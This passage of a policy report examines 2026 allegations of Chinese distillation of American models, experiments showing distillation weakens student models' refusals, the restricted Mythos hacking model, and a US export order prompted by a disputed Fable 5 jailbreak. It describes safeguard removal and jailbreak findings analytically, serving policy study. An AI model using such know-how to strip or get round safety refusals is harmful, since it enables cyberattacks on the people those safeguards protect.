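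The student doesn't receive the teacher's weights, its training data or the methods that produced its skills, and it learns less about subjects the collector never asked about. Reuters adds that distillation cannot reproduce a leading model's full capabilities or remove the need for advanced computing power.

### The allegations of 2026

In February, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic each said they had suffered distillation attacks, according to the legal news site Lawfare. Google described one that used 100,000 queries to its Gemini models. Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of generating over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed more than 150,000 exchanges to DeepSeek, 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and 13 million to MiniMax.

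In June, Anthropic made a larger accusation in a letter to two American senators. It said operators affiliated with Alibaba had generated more than 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 accounts between 22 April and 5 June, as reported in AsiaOne's *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* (2026). Alibaba did not immediately respond to Reuters, which had seen the letter. That averages about 26 exchanges per account per day, so any one account could pass for an ordinary busy customer.

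Anthropic doesn't offer Claude commercially in China. It says the developers got access through resellers, one of which ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with those of unrelated customers. It linked the campaigns to particular companies through internet addresses, technical data attached to requests and, in some cases, information from other firms. Some of that technical data matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

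These clues are specific and hard to explain as coincidence. But Anthropic holds the records, competes with the companies it accuses, and cites the campaigns as a reason to keep export controls on chips. SCSP's *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models* (2026) describes the counts as allegations that nobody has independently verified, though SCSP is an American policy group that takes the threat seriously. The paper also warns that a reseller's existence doesn't prove that all its customers are distilling.

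The American government took up the accusations in July, when Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, alleged that Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Fable 5 on a large scale, according to Chow (2026), in *Trump tech official accuses China's Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*. Randy Xian, a Moonshot employee, replied that Fable had gone public on 1 July and Kimi K3 on 15 July, implying that this was too little time to train a new frontier model. Shen (2026), in *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3*, also reports that outside experts called the accusation reckless and pointed out that a model's output is not copyrighted.

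Xian's dates make it very unlikely that most of Kimi K3's training relied on Fable, but they don't rule out a short final round of training on Fable's answers. Some customers also had access to Fable before July, until Anthropic switched it off worldwide after American restrictions of 12 June. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report* (2026), published in September, mentions one case of illicit distillation involving a model of the Fable or Mythos class. This is consistent with the accusation against Moonshot but does not prove it.

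On 8 September, three American security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, alleged in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026) that DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI had extracted billions of tokens from American models, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. The agencies also allege that distillation is the core of the six companies' strategy, and assert that Moonshot used a significant amount of Fable 5 data to train Kimi K3.

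Some of the dates in this advisory are inconsistent. The agencies list GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. But OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5 in September, months after R1 came out. Later versions of DeepSeek's models might explain the list, but the discrepancy is a reason to check the underlying records before relying on the details.

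China's Ministry of Commerce called the allegations groundless the next day. It described distillation as a neutral technique that American companies use too, and threatened countermeasures if Washington punished Chinese firms, according to *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026), an article in the state-run *Global Times*. The ministry had already claimed in July that many American companies distilled Chinese models.

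### What governments did

Distillation is not illegal in itself, although OpenAI and Anthropic both restrict the use of their models' output to train competitors. Osmonbekov (2026) reported in *Fortune* in June that American export controls did not cover unauthorised distillation. Reuters reports that American officials raised the matter with Chinese regulators in Chengdu in July. According to Reuters, the regulators said they were open to acting against theft of intellectual property but made no concrete commitments.

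The American response has mostly been advice. In April, the White House said it would share information about distillation attempts with companies, according to the security professionals' association ASIS International. The September advisory recommended that companies watch for suspicious accounts, pool what they learn and subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers. Altering answers could harm legitimate customers mistaken for distillers, particularly those who rely on the answers for medical or security work.

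Sharma (2026) reports in *Open-Weight Diplomacy* that after Kimi K3 the US administration was also weighing stronger measures: trade restrictions on Moonshot, sanctions, and legal liability for American companies that host Chinese models. Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and more than 230 other companies and organisations signed a letter against broad restrictions on open models. The Chinese government was reportedly considering export controls on the weights of China's most advanced models.

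### Does a student inherit its teacher's safeguards?

Anthropic argues that illicitly distilled models are unlikely to keep the original model's safeguards, so dangerous abilities spread without them. Kratsios went further in an April memorandum, alleging that distillation lets foreign developers deliberately strip security protocols, according to the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026).

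Anthropic is right about some safeguards. Content filters and account monitoring run outside the original model, so a student model can't acquire them from the original's answers. Refusals, however, are answers, so a student can learn to refuse if the collector sends dangerous requests and keeps the refusals. But a collector who wants programming skill has no reason to do either.

Budathoki and colleagues tested how training on harmless material affects a model's refusals. They took three small models that already refused most harmful requests and distilled a larger model from the same family into each, using about 15,000 ordinary instructions. They ran the training in two formats, one with plain text and one with the hidden markers that chatbots use to separate a user's words from the model's. Then they tried harmful requests from four standard test sets. The table gives the percentage of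 harmful requests that succeeded on the test where each model's refusals weakened most.

| Student | Test | Before distillation | After, plain text | After, chat format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | HarmBench | 12.2% | 29.8% | 39.8% |
| Gemma 2 2B | SORRY-Bench | 16.0% | 19.2% | 51.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | HarmBench | 17.7% | 17.8% | 30.8% |

The students also learned more from the chat format. Llama's score for following instructions, which measures overlap with reference answers, rose from 19.8 to 29.0 in the chat format but only to 24.8 in plain text. The same training therefore made the model more useful and weakened its refusals. But the effect on refusals varied widely between tests. On AdvBench, another set of harmful requests, success rates stayed below 6% for all three students.

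Further training on harmless material can weaken a model's refusals by itself, and distillation sometimes weakens them more. When Budathoki and colleagues trained Gemma on the same instructions in the chat format without a teacher, 53.2% of the SORRY-Bench requests succeeded, slightly more than after distillation. For Llama on HarmBench, 22.5% succeeded without a teacher, well below the 39.8% with one.

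Even a developer who tries to copy another model's refusals may fail. *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (2026) reports that training other models on safe answers from OpenAI's o1-mini made them less safe. Attempts to trick o1-mini itself succeeded only 3.1% of the time, and the researchers suspect that the training magnified o1-mini's few mistakes. The study covered several languages, so it is relevant to countries where a model's original safety training was already weak.

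*SafeSteer* (2026) got better results with a more controlled method. It adjusted a teacher model to refuse nearly everything, then distilled those refusals into student models. The students became safer, and a test on 805 ordinary instructions showed that they had not picked up the teacher's tendency to refuse harmless requests.

A student can also pick up a teacher's traits from data that have nothing to do with them, an effect researchers discovered in 2025 and called "subliminal learning". *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation* (2026) describes a way to measure this for safety, by suppressing a teacher's refusals by a chosen amount and seeing how much of the change reaches the student. The 2025 experiments found the effect only when teacher and student started from the same base model. Claude and the Chinese models have different origins, so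 the effect probably matters little in the disputed cases.

The experiments support a weaker claim than the White House's. Distillation can pass on abilities without refusals, and often does unless somebody works to prevent it, but the developer still decides what restraints to add afterwards. DeepSeek's alleged requests to Claude are an example of the same control over content. Anthropic says DeepSeek used some of them to ask for censorship-safe alternatives to questions about dissidents and party leaders, probably to train its own models to avoid those subjects. MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, argues that because people can remove safety features from both open and closed models, regulators should require tests and safeguards for both.

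### Did Kimi K3's teachers hold back?

A student model can't learn from answers that its teacher model doesn't give. The Decoder suggests this as an explanation for why Kimi K3 did well on general tests but fell far behind the leading American models at writing exploits. Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking requests, so a collection of Claude's answers would include plenty of ordinary programming but very little exploit writing. The American models got their high exploit-writing scores in tests without those filters.

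If this is right, a closed model's filters prevent some copying as well as some misuse. A distilled model might then lack both its teacher's safeguards and the abilities those safeguards protected most closely.

The explanation is plausible, but it assumes that Moonshot trained heavily on Claude's answers, which is disputed. Writing exploits is also among the hardest tasks the testers set, so a model that is slightly weaker overall may fail at it for that reason alone. A proper test would train two copies of one model on a teacher's answers, include exploit material for only one of them, and compare the results.

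Later models suggest that withholding answers does not work for long. The American agencies accuse Z.AI of distillation too, yet its GLM-5.3 more than doubled GLM-5.2's results on exploitation tests within two months. Because a computer can automatically check whether an attack succeeded, a developer can train a model without a teacher model by giving it flawed programs to attack and rewarding each success.

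### Publication, staff, theft and rediscovery

Know-how also crosses borders in ways that involve no contact with a foreign model.

| Route | What has to move | How fast | What an outside assessor could observe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distillation | a model's answers | weeks to collect them, then training time | little without the provider's records |
| Published research | a description of a method | at once, but readers must still train a model | nearly everything that authors publish |
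| Movement of staff | people and their practical experience | months | job advertisements and career histories |
| Theft of weights | one set of files | hours, once a thief has access | almost nothing unless the victim detects it |
| Independent rediscovery | nothing | months or years | chip purchases, data centres and test scores |

Published research is the easiest of these routes to study. Reuters could trace the spread of distillation in China because researchers and companies had written about it. In a February 2026 paper, a team from Shanghai Jiao Tong University and the delivery company Meituan explained how it used GPT-4o's plans for coordinating several AI agents to train a smaller model to make such plans. A paper gives readers a method but not the computing power to apply it, and companies can leave out whatever they consider most valuable.

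Staff who change employers take knowledge that papers omit, such as which training runs failed and why. An engineer who knows that an approach does not work can save a new employer months of computing. An assessor could follow hiring through job advertisements, which Reuters used in its review, but could not see what a new employee tells colleagues. Training programmes spread more basic skills. Huawei has promised courses for 300,000 people in Pakistan and half as many in sub-Saharan Africa, according to Sharma. Such courses are more likely to help countries use and adapt models than build frontier ones.

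American officials describe distillation as theft, but theft of the weights themselves would be much worse. Kratsios concedes in his memorandum that distilled copies lack the full capabilities of the originals. A stolen model would lack only its outer safeguards. Copying 2.8 terabytes of weights, about the size of Kimi K3, would take just over six hours at one gigabit per second. In 2023, Meta shared the weights of its first Llama model with approved researchers, and within about a week somebody had posted them publicly. If a thief posted a restricted model's weights in the same way, defenders might have no time to prepare.

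### How quickly others would get there anyway

Independent rediscovery becomes easier as training methods improve. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, estimated that the computing needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. If that rate still held, a developer with a fraction f of the leader's computing would reach the leader's present level after

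t = 8 × log₂(1/f) months.

By the United Nations panel's figures, China had a fifth as much known AI computing power as the United States, so f = 1/5 and the delay is about 19 months. Ho and colleagues' range for the halving time, 5 to 14 months, gives a delay of 12 to 33 months, but the measured lag in hacking is only four to seven months.

If these inputs are roughly right, something besides cheaper training must have shortened the lag. It could be distillation, better engineering, computing that Chinese companies rent abroad, or a decision to put a large share of a smaller budget into one model. National totals are also a poor guide to a single company's training run, and methods may now be improving faster than they did up to 2023.

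Published training costs can make rediscovery look cheaper than it is. DeepSeek said that training V3 cost $5.6 million, a figure that excluded its earlier research and experiments. The American agencies call the figure misleading because it also leaves out the cost of the data that DeepSeek allegedly obtained through distillation. A company that wanted to repeat the result without a teacher model would have to pay for both the research and the data.

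### What blocking one route achieves

Blocking a route delays a capability only until it arrives by another:

time gained = time by the next-fastest route − time by the blocked route.

Suppose a developer could copy a hacking ability through distillation in 5 months or develop it independently in 19. Blocking distillation would delay the developer by 14 months. If a published paper let the same developer build the ability in 7 months, blocking distillation would delay it by only 2. The developer would eventually get the ability in both cases, but a 2-month delay could give the hospitals in the earlier example enough time to install a repair, and a 14-month delay would let them replace old software.

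An American official told Reuters that industrial-scale distillation was the main reason Chinese models had caught up. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations disputed this, saying distillation was one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. If they are right, blocking distillation would do little to slow Chinese developers.

SCSP accepts that test scores alone cannot separate the effect of distillation from that of Chinese engineering. Its chart of Epoch AI's index of general ability shows the American lead shrinking from about 26 points in September 2023 to about 3 in January 2025, then growing to about 9 by November 2025. According to the American agencies, DeepSeek was distilling throughout the period when the lead grew, so distillation did not guarantee that China would keep catching up, though the lead might have grown further without it.

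The long-term effect could be larger than the immediate one. The Shanghai researchers who distilled o1 warned that relying on the technique could stifle original research and leave developers dependent on others' breakthroughs. If a company in that position lost access to the stronger model's answers, it would be set back by more than a few months, because it would first have to build the research capacity it had neglected. But losing access would also give it a strong reason to build that capacity.

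Successfully blocking distillation would provide a better test. If distillation explains most of the catching up, the lag should lengthen within a few model releases after American companies stop it. AISI found in December that the lag in hacking ability had stayed about the same, three months after the agencies told companies to tighten their defences. If the defences had worked, this would suggest that distillation matters less, but they may have stopped very little. To find out, an assessor would need the companies' records of how much distillation they blocked and how much got through.

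## Restricted access: Mythos and the US export order of June 2026

A developer can also keep a model from spreading. On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that was far better than its predecessors at finding and exploiting software flaws, and gave access only to organisations it chose. In June, the US government barred all foreigners from the next version, Mythos 5. It also barred them from Fable 5, which had the same underlying model with stronger safeguards and which Anthropic had just released to the public.

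### The limited release of Mythos Preview

In AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, the model solved 73% of expert-level hacking tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. It took over "The Last Ones", the simulated company network, in three of ten attempts. On average it completed 22 of the 32 steps, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6, the next best model. It failed on a second network, "Cooling Tower", which imitates an industrial site, because it got stuck on the office systems there. AISI therefore learned little about its skill with industrial controls.

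AISI allowed 100 million tokens per attempt, and results were still improving at that limit, so an attacker who used more tokens would probably do better. A newer version of Mythos Preview later completed both networks, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations*. However, neither network had active defenders, and AISI concluded only that the model could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had a way in.

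Anthropic called its restricted programme Project Glasswing. The eleven launch partners listed in its *Claude Project Glasswing* are all American and include Microsoft, Apple, Google, Cisco, the Linux Foundation and one bank, JPMorganChase. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also received access, and Anthropic promised up to $100 million in free use. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock now offers Claude Mythos Preview (Gated Research Preview)* (2026) explains that these companies and open-source projects were selected because hundreds of millions of people depend on their software, so repairs there would reach the most users.

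Some independent observers agreed with the decision. Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, noted that the model had already found serious flaws in every major operating system and web browser. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, Willison (2026) argued that the industry needed time to prepare because similar models would soon follow.

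### Governments and banks without access

Requests from abroad began within days. By 17 April, three Indian financial technology companies, One97 Communications, Razorpay and Pine Labs, had asked Anthropic for access to Mythos to look for flaws in their own systems, according to Bloomberg's *Nervous Indian Fintechs Push Anthropic for Access to Mythos* (2026). India's finance minister, Nirmala Sitharaman, met bank chiefs and central bank officials on 23 April. Surabhi (2026) reported in *Mythos impact* that banks were asked at the meeting to secure their systems in advance.

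Joachim Nagel, president of Germany's central bank, the Bundesbank, objected partly on grounds of competition. He said that all relevant institutions should have access "to avoid competitive distortions", according to Bloomberg's *Mythos Access Must Be Granted on Level Playing Field, Nagel Says* (2026). His colleague Michael Theurer, who supervises banks, wanted European governments to officially request access from Anthropic, "or rather the United States". He told Canepa (2026), in *EU should seek access to Anthropic's Mythos, Bundesbank says*, that German banks understood the threat but could not test which of their weaknesses the model would find.

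By mid-May, large US banks with early access to Mythos were rushing to fix scores of weaknesses it had found in their systems, according to a Reuters report in Insurance Journal (2026). Frank Elderson, vice-chair of the supervisory arm of the European Central Bank (ECB), told euro-area banks that "lack of access is not an excuse for inaction" and that it made their preparations more urgent. He was right that they could install updates faster and rehearse their recovery plans without the model, but a bank that doesn't know where its weaknesses are has to spread its effort over all its systems.

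Banks looked for substitutes. The Swiss bank UBS kept in close contact with technology partners that were testing Mythos, according to S&P Global. heise's *Anthropic opens Mythos* reports that the French bank BNP Paribas expanded its work with Mistral AI, a Paris developer.

Japan got access before the European Union. Its finance minister, Satsuki Katayama, met the US Treasury Secretary on 12 May. The next day, a source told Reuters that Japan's three largest banks would have Mythos in about two weeks, according to The Star's *Japan megabanks to gain access to Anthropic's Mythos in about two weeks* (2026). OpenAI also agreed to give some Japanese financial institutions its own restricted model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, "in coordination with the U.S. government", as Katayama put it in the Financial Services Agency's *Press Conference by KATAYAMA Satsuki* (2026). Jiji Press' *Japanese Govt, Banks among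 150 Entities Newly Given Mythos Access* (2026) reports that she said on 2 June that the Japanese government and several financial institutions had received access to Mythos. No public record explains why Japan came first, but Theurer's remark and Katayama's meetings suggest that both governments thought Washington had a say in who got access.

The Japanese organisations were part of a larger expansion. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 new members in more than 15 countries, from sectors such as power, water and healthcare. For most of them, Anthropic estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. It also expected hundreds of thousands of organisations to eventually need such tools. The programme therefore reached a tiny fraction of them, and most countries still had no member.

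### How a model that stays at home changes risk abroad

Mythos Preview could affect a bank in Nairobi or Lisbon even though nobody outside the programme could use it, because banks everywhere use the same operating systems, browsers and cloud services. A flaw in one widely used program exposes many institutions at once. *Artificial Intelligence and Cybersecurity in the Financial Sector* (Adrian, Gaidosch and colleagues, 2026), a note from the International Monetary Fund (IMF), identifies shared infrastructure and common suppliers as the main reason AI-assisted attacks could threaten the whole financial system.

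Shared software also spreads fixes. When Microsoft uses Mythos to find a flaw and then fixes it, the bank in Nairobi gets the fix in its next update, even if it has no access to the model. But if an American bank finds a flaw in a program that only it uses, the fix helps only that bank.

Repairs of this second kind can even make other banks worse off. Suppose criminals make 100 attempts a month on ten equally weak banks, ten on each. Five of the banks get the model and repair their own systems so well that the criminals give up on them. If the criminals turn to the other five, each of those faces 20 attempts a month, although no criminal has used the model. If the first five had instead found flaws in software that all ten use, all ten would be safer.

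Some real attackers, though not all, move on when they meet stronger defences. In a 2026 speech to investors, *Strengthening operational resilience for the age of AI*, the ECB supervisor Elderson said that stronger defences at banks had prompted many attackers to choose less prepared sectors. In *Financial stability risks mount as artificial intelligence fuels cyberattacks* (2026), the IMF warns of the same movement between countries, with attackers targeting regions where defences are weak, and expects emerging and developing economies to suffer disproportionately.

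A shared fix also puts anyone who installs it late at risk, because attackers can study it to find the flaw. Models can work backwards from a fix within minutes, according to The Next Web's *The ECB is convening banks to fix the cybersecurity flaws*. Building a working attack takes longer, but the Firefox experiment by Ament and colleagues suggests that attackers can still do it before many banks install the update. A programme that produces thousands of fixes therefore helps countries that update quickly but can endanger those that don't.

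Whether Glasswing raised or lowered risk in a particular country depends on how much of the repair work went into shared software. Anthropic's choice of partners heavily favoured shared software, which is good evidence that the programme helped people abroad on balance. The evidence would be stronger if Anthropic had published how many of the flaws were in shared software and how many users had installed the fixes. Anthropic acknowledged in June that checking, reporting and repairing flaws had become the bottleneck, so not all of the 10,000 or more serious flaws that partners had found by then had been repaired.

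### The export order of 12 June

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. The public could use Fable 5, while only a small number of Glasswing partners received Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards. British and American officials had reviewed Fable 5 before its release, according to CEPA, a foreign policy institute. A week before the release, the White House had issued an executive order setting up voluntary reviews of new frontier models.

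At 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department. The letter required the company to get a licence before any foreign person could use either model, whether that person was in Berlin or in Anthropic's San Francisco offices. HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026), a law firm's analysis, reports that the department gave the company 90 minutes. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for every customer, including Americans. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the company's other models stayed available.

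On 26 June, a second letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick exempted a list of "trusted partners" from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) quotes the letter, which also exempted foreign employees of the partners and of Anthropic. The letter did not mention Fable 5 (Fortune, 2026). Four days later, Commerce withdrew the entire order, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July.

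| From | Fable 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | the public, worldwide | a small number of Glasswing partners |
| 12 June | no customers | no customers |
| 26 June | no customers | approved US organisations |
| 1 July | the public, worldwide | approved US organisations; access abroad still under discussion |
| September | the public, worldwide | also the EU's cybersecurity agency |

Users abroad lost access to Fable 5 for about 19 days, but the interruption to Mythos 5 lasted much longer. According to The Next Web, Mythos had found flaws in systems that Europeans rely on, but no European institution could see the findings. At the end of May, it reported, Anthropic offered access to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. On 1 July, the European Commission said the offer "has not yet concretely materialized in effective access" following the American ban, according to MLex's *EU to 'intensify'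 Anthropic discussions over Claude Mythos access* (2026).

ENISA began testing Mythos 5 in September, after a three-month delay that the American order only partly explains. Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay* reports that ENISA and Anthropic spent months negotiating the nature and scope of the access, which covers only defensive work. ENISA got access to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra much faster, within about a week of its release on 3 September, according to The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra*. By then, the Commission had new powers over such models under the AI Act, but it has not said whether they influenced either company.

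### What the disputed bypass could do

The government acted on a report by researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and rents it computers. The researchers had found a jailbreak, a way around Fable 5's safeguards. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that David Sacks, formerly the White House's chief adviser on AI, said the jailbreak made a "cyber weapon" operable and that Anthropic had refused to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model. A senior official told Politico that the order was "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us", as quoted in IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* says that Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that unlocked the stronger model's full hacking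 abilities.

Anthropic gave a very different account, saying that the method amounted to asking the model to read some software and fix its flaws, and that the method revealed a few flaws and produced one demonstration of an attack. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws when the company gave them the same work. Every model it tried could produce the attack demonstration, even its own small and much older Haiku 4.5.

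If those tests are right, the order protected nobody from the attack in the report, since a foreign user could get the same help from a Chinese model. Anthropic ran the tests on its own product and had an interest in this result. But R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* reports that a security researcher who reviewed the findings also said the Amazon team had been "asking questions normal defenders would ask AI". The government gave its evidence verbally and has not published anything that shows Fable 5 doing more than weaker models. The public evidence doesn't settle the most important question, which is whether the same method would have worked on harder targets.

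Between the order and its withdrawal, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the method in more than 99% of cases and sends blocked requests to an older model, Opus 4.8. As a result, programmers got more false alarms during ordinary work. According to Anthropic, CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong.

The company also promised to give the US government earlier access to new models and their safeguards, tell it quickly about serious jailbreaks, and provide staff and computing power for joint research. In his letter lifting the controls, Lutnick cited Anthropic's agreement to detect and address security risks, according to DW. The model's abilities were the same on 1 July as on 12 June, and users in countries such as Brazil and Kenya regained access to it with one additional filter. Only the US government gained any right to be told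 about future jailbreaks.

Anthropic also proposed a way to judge how serious a jailbreak is, which it is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The draft has four criteria:

- how far the jailbreak takes a user beyond tools that are already available;
- how many kinds of attack it works for;
- how much effort it takes to turn it into a real attack;
- how easily someone could find out about it.

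By Anthropic's account, the Amazon method would score very low on the first criterion. That criterion also matters most for assessing risk abroad, because the tools attackers already have include open-weight models from other countries. Those models keep improving, so the same jailbreak should score lower every few months.

### Is using a model an export?

The letter of 12 June was an "is informed" letter. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export control agency, can use such a letter to tell a single company privately that it needs a licence for a particular export. The requirement takes effect immediately, without public consultation. BIS has often sent these letters to makers of chips and chip equipment about particular customers in China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*. It had never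 before used one to cut off all foreigners.

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies the two legal grounds in the letter. One is a law that allows temporary controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a rule about exports that might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. This rule fits the order badly because it concerns particular countries, and the order also covered Canadians.

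The order also relied on the "deemed export" rule. Under American law, a company that releases controlled technology or source code to a foreigner inside the United States is treated as exporting it to that person's home country. For example, letting a Brazilian engineer read controlled source code in California counts as exporting it to Brazil. American citizens and permanent residents don't count as foreigners under this rule.

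Whether the rule covers an AI model depends on what the company is supposed to have exported. Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, considers three possibilities.

Model weights fit export law best because they are the technology itself. But ordinary customers never receive them, so a control on weights would apply only to the foreign employees who handle them, some of whom are needed to repair the safeguards.

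The models' answers are a second possibility. The rules define technology as information needed to develop or use a controlled item, and working instructions for an attack might qualify. That would justify blocking certain answers, which filters are meant to do. To justify stopping all use, the government would have to show that the filters don't work, which leads back to the dispute about the Amazon report. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* also observes that the letter named the two models and did not mention particular kinds of answer.

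The third possibility is that access itself is the export, but the government's own record weighs against this. In advisory opinions published in 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS treated customers' use of software over the internet as outside its controls. In January 2026, the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to bring remote use of controlled technology under export law. Mayer Brown takes the bill as a sign that Congress thought BIS lacked this power.

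The best argument for treating access as an export is that access makes distillation possible, so selling it could amount to handing over the technology slowly. *Is Access to Fable an Export?* answers with a comparison to ordinary software. A skilled programmer can partly reconstruct a program's source code from the version that computers run, yet the deemed-export rule exempts that version. If sharing a program doesn't count as exporting the source code that someone could laboriously reconstruct from it, it is hard to see why giving access to a model should count as exporting the technology that someone could distill from it. The comparison is good, but distilling a model may be much easier than reconstructing a large program, and the government could argue that this difference matters.

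Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June to have the order struck down. Commerce withdrew the order a week later through another private letter. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, complains that the settlement left no published standard for what triggered the order or what satisfied the government. A company abroad that builds a product on an American model still can't tell what might cause it to lose access.

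Export rules also exempt software that is widely available to the public, and they have so far not covered open-weight models. American law can therefore more easily stop foreigners from using a closed model, whose developer monitors it for misuse, than from using an open-weight model, which nobody monitors. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that controls can still work on open models, but only at the right chokepoints. The most obvious chokepoint is the chips used to train them.

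### Chips in overseas data centres

Chinese developers had been able to use Nvidia's chips without importing them, by renting computing power in data centres outside China. A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 restricts this. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, explains that advanced AI chips now require a licence if they are used in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. The licence requirement applies to the chips, so it doesn't depend on whether using a model counts as an export.

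The rule could slow the development of the open-weight models that other countries use and worry about. Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses this computing power entirely, according to unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026).

A Moonshot model released four months behind the best closed models would be ten months behind when replaced if its successor took six months, and 16 months behind if its successor took a year. The longer wait would give defenders up to six months in which Moonshot's best published model is older than it would otherwise have been. But they would lose this gain if another developer published a better model in the meantime, and Moonshot's forecast assumes a complete loss of access, which the rule may not cause.

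Earlier chip controls give some reason for doubt. In *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations of the U.S. AI Industry?*, Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026) point out that the gap between American and Chinese models narrowed during three years of restrictions. They think the controls may have accelerated this by pushing Chinese companies to build cheaper models and give them away. The gap might also have narrowed faster without the controls, but nobody can observe what would have happened. If Moonshot's forecast is accurate, computing power abroad mattered a great deal to at least one company, which suggests that earlier controls were weak partly because they didn't block access to it.

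### The case for denying access

The main benefit of restriction is time. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have comparable models within 6 to 12 months. *Cyber risks sharpen as open-source AI closes gap with frontier models* (Figueiredo, 2026) reports that Andrew Strait, a senior AISI official, thought open models might be only 5 to 7 months behind.

Some defenders had more of this time than others. The first partners had nearly five months before Z.AI published the weights of GLM-5.3, a model with comparable abilities, and the Japanese institutions that joined in June had about three. ENISA had none, because by September anyone could download GLM-5.3. The EU still benefited from others' repairs to shared software, but its agency could not use the time to look for flaws in the systems it is meant to protect.

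Restricting access also keeps the number of capable attackers small. AISI's tests support restriction. Once testers had directed Mythos Preview and given it network access, it carried out multi-stage attacks on weakly defended networks by itself, work that would take human professionals days. The IMF says even non-experts could use the model to find and exploit flaws. The IMF agrees that limited availability helps for now, but expects leaks and competing models to erode the advantage quickly and doubts that "temporary containment" can replace lasting defences.

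The government's order needs a separate argument, because Fable 5 already had safeguards. Dilyn Loveless, an export lawyer, gives the strongest version in *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*. Loveless argues that if officials believe a jailbreak may give foreigners dangerous abilities, the cautious course is to stop access first and settle the technical dispute later. Suspending access to a closed model can be reversed, unlike a theft of data.

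This argument is sound when officials have little time and the possible harm is large. But they should count only the harm that the model adds beyond what attackers can already do with existing tools. Testing a weaker model from another company takes a few minutes, so 90 minutes would have been enough to find out whether such a model could reproduce the Amazon demonstration. The argument justifies a pause of a day or two much better than one of 19 days.

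### The case against

Critics say the restriction left allies exposed, drove customers to open models, and damaged trust in American suppliers. The evidence for these claims varies.

The first has direct support from the people affected. German supervisors said their banks could not test their own systems, while American banks found scores of weaknesses in theirs. The order made this worse by restricting access by nationality, which is a poor guide to who is dangerous or who can help. The rule excluded an engineer at a European power company but not a criminal in Ohio. Nearly 80 security executives and experts asked the government to lift the restrictions. These critics have shown that allies lost an opportunity to defend themselves, but none identifies an attack abroad that access to Mythos would have prevented, and the resulting damage is unknown.

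Graylin and Rosenwasser make the second complaint. Z.AI released GLM-5.2 the day after the order and advertised it as a model without borders. Rio de Janeiro's city government published its own model, built on Alibaba's, a day later. Sakana, a Japanese developer, promised "frontier capability without the risk of export controls". Graylin and Rosenwasser also report that Chinese open-weight models accounted for less than 2% of traffic on OpenRouter in late 2024 and about 61% of use among the top models in 2026.

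This evidence doesn't show that the order led many customers to switch models. Models take a long time to train, so GLM-5.2 and the Rio model must have been nearly finished by 12 June, and at most the order affected when and how their developers announced them. Most of the growth on OpenRouter also came before the order. A better test would compare foreign customers' choices before and after June, separating those who had used Fable 5 from those who hadn't.

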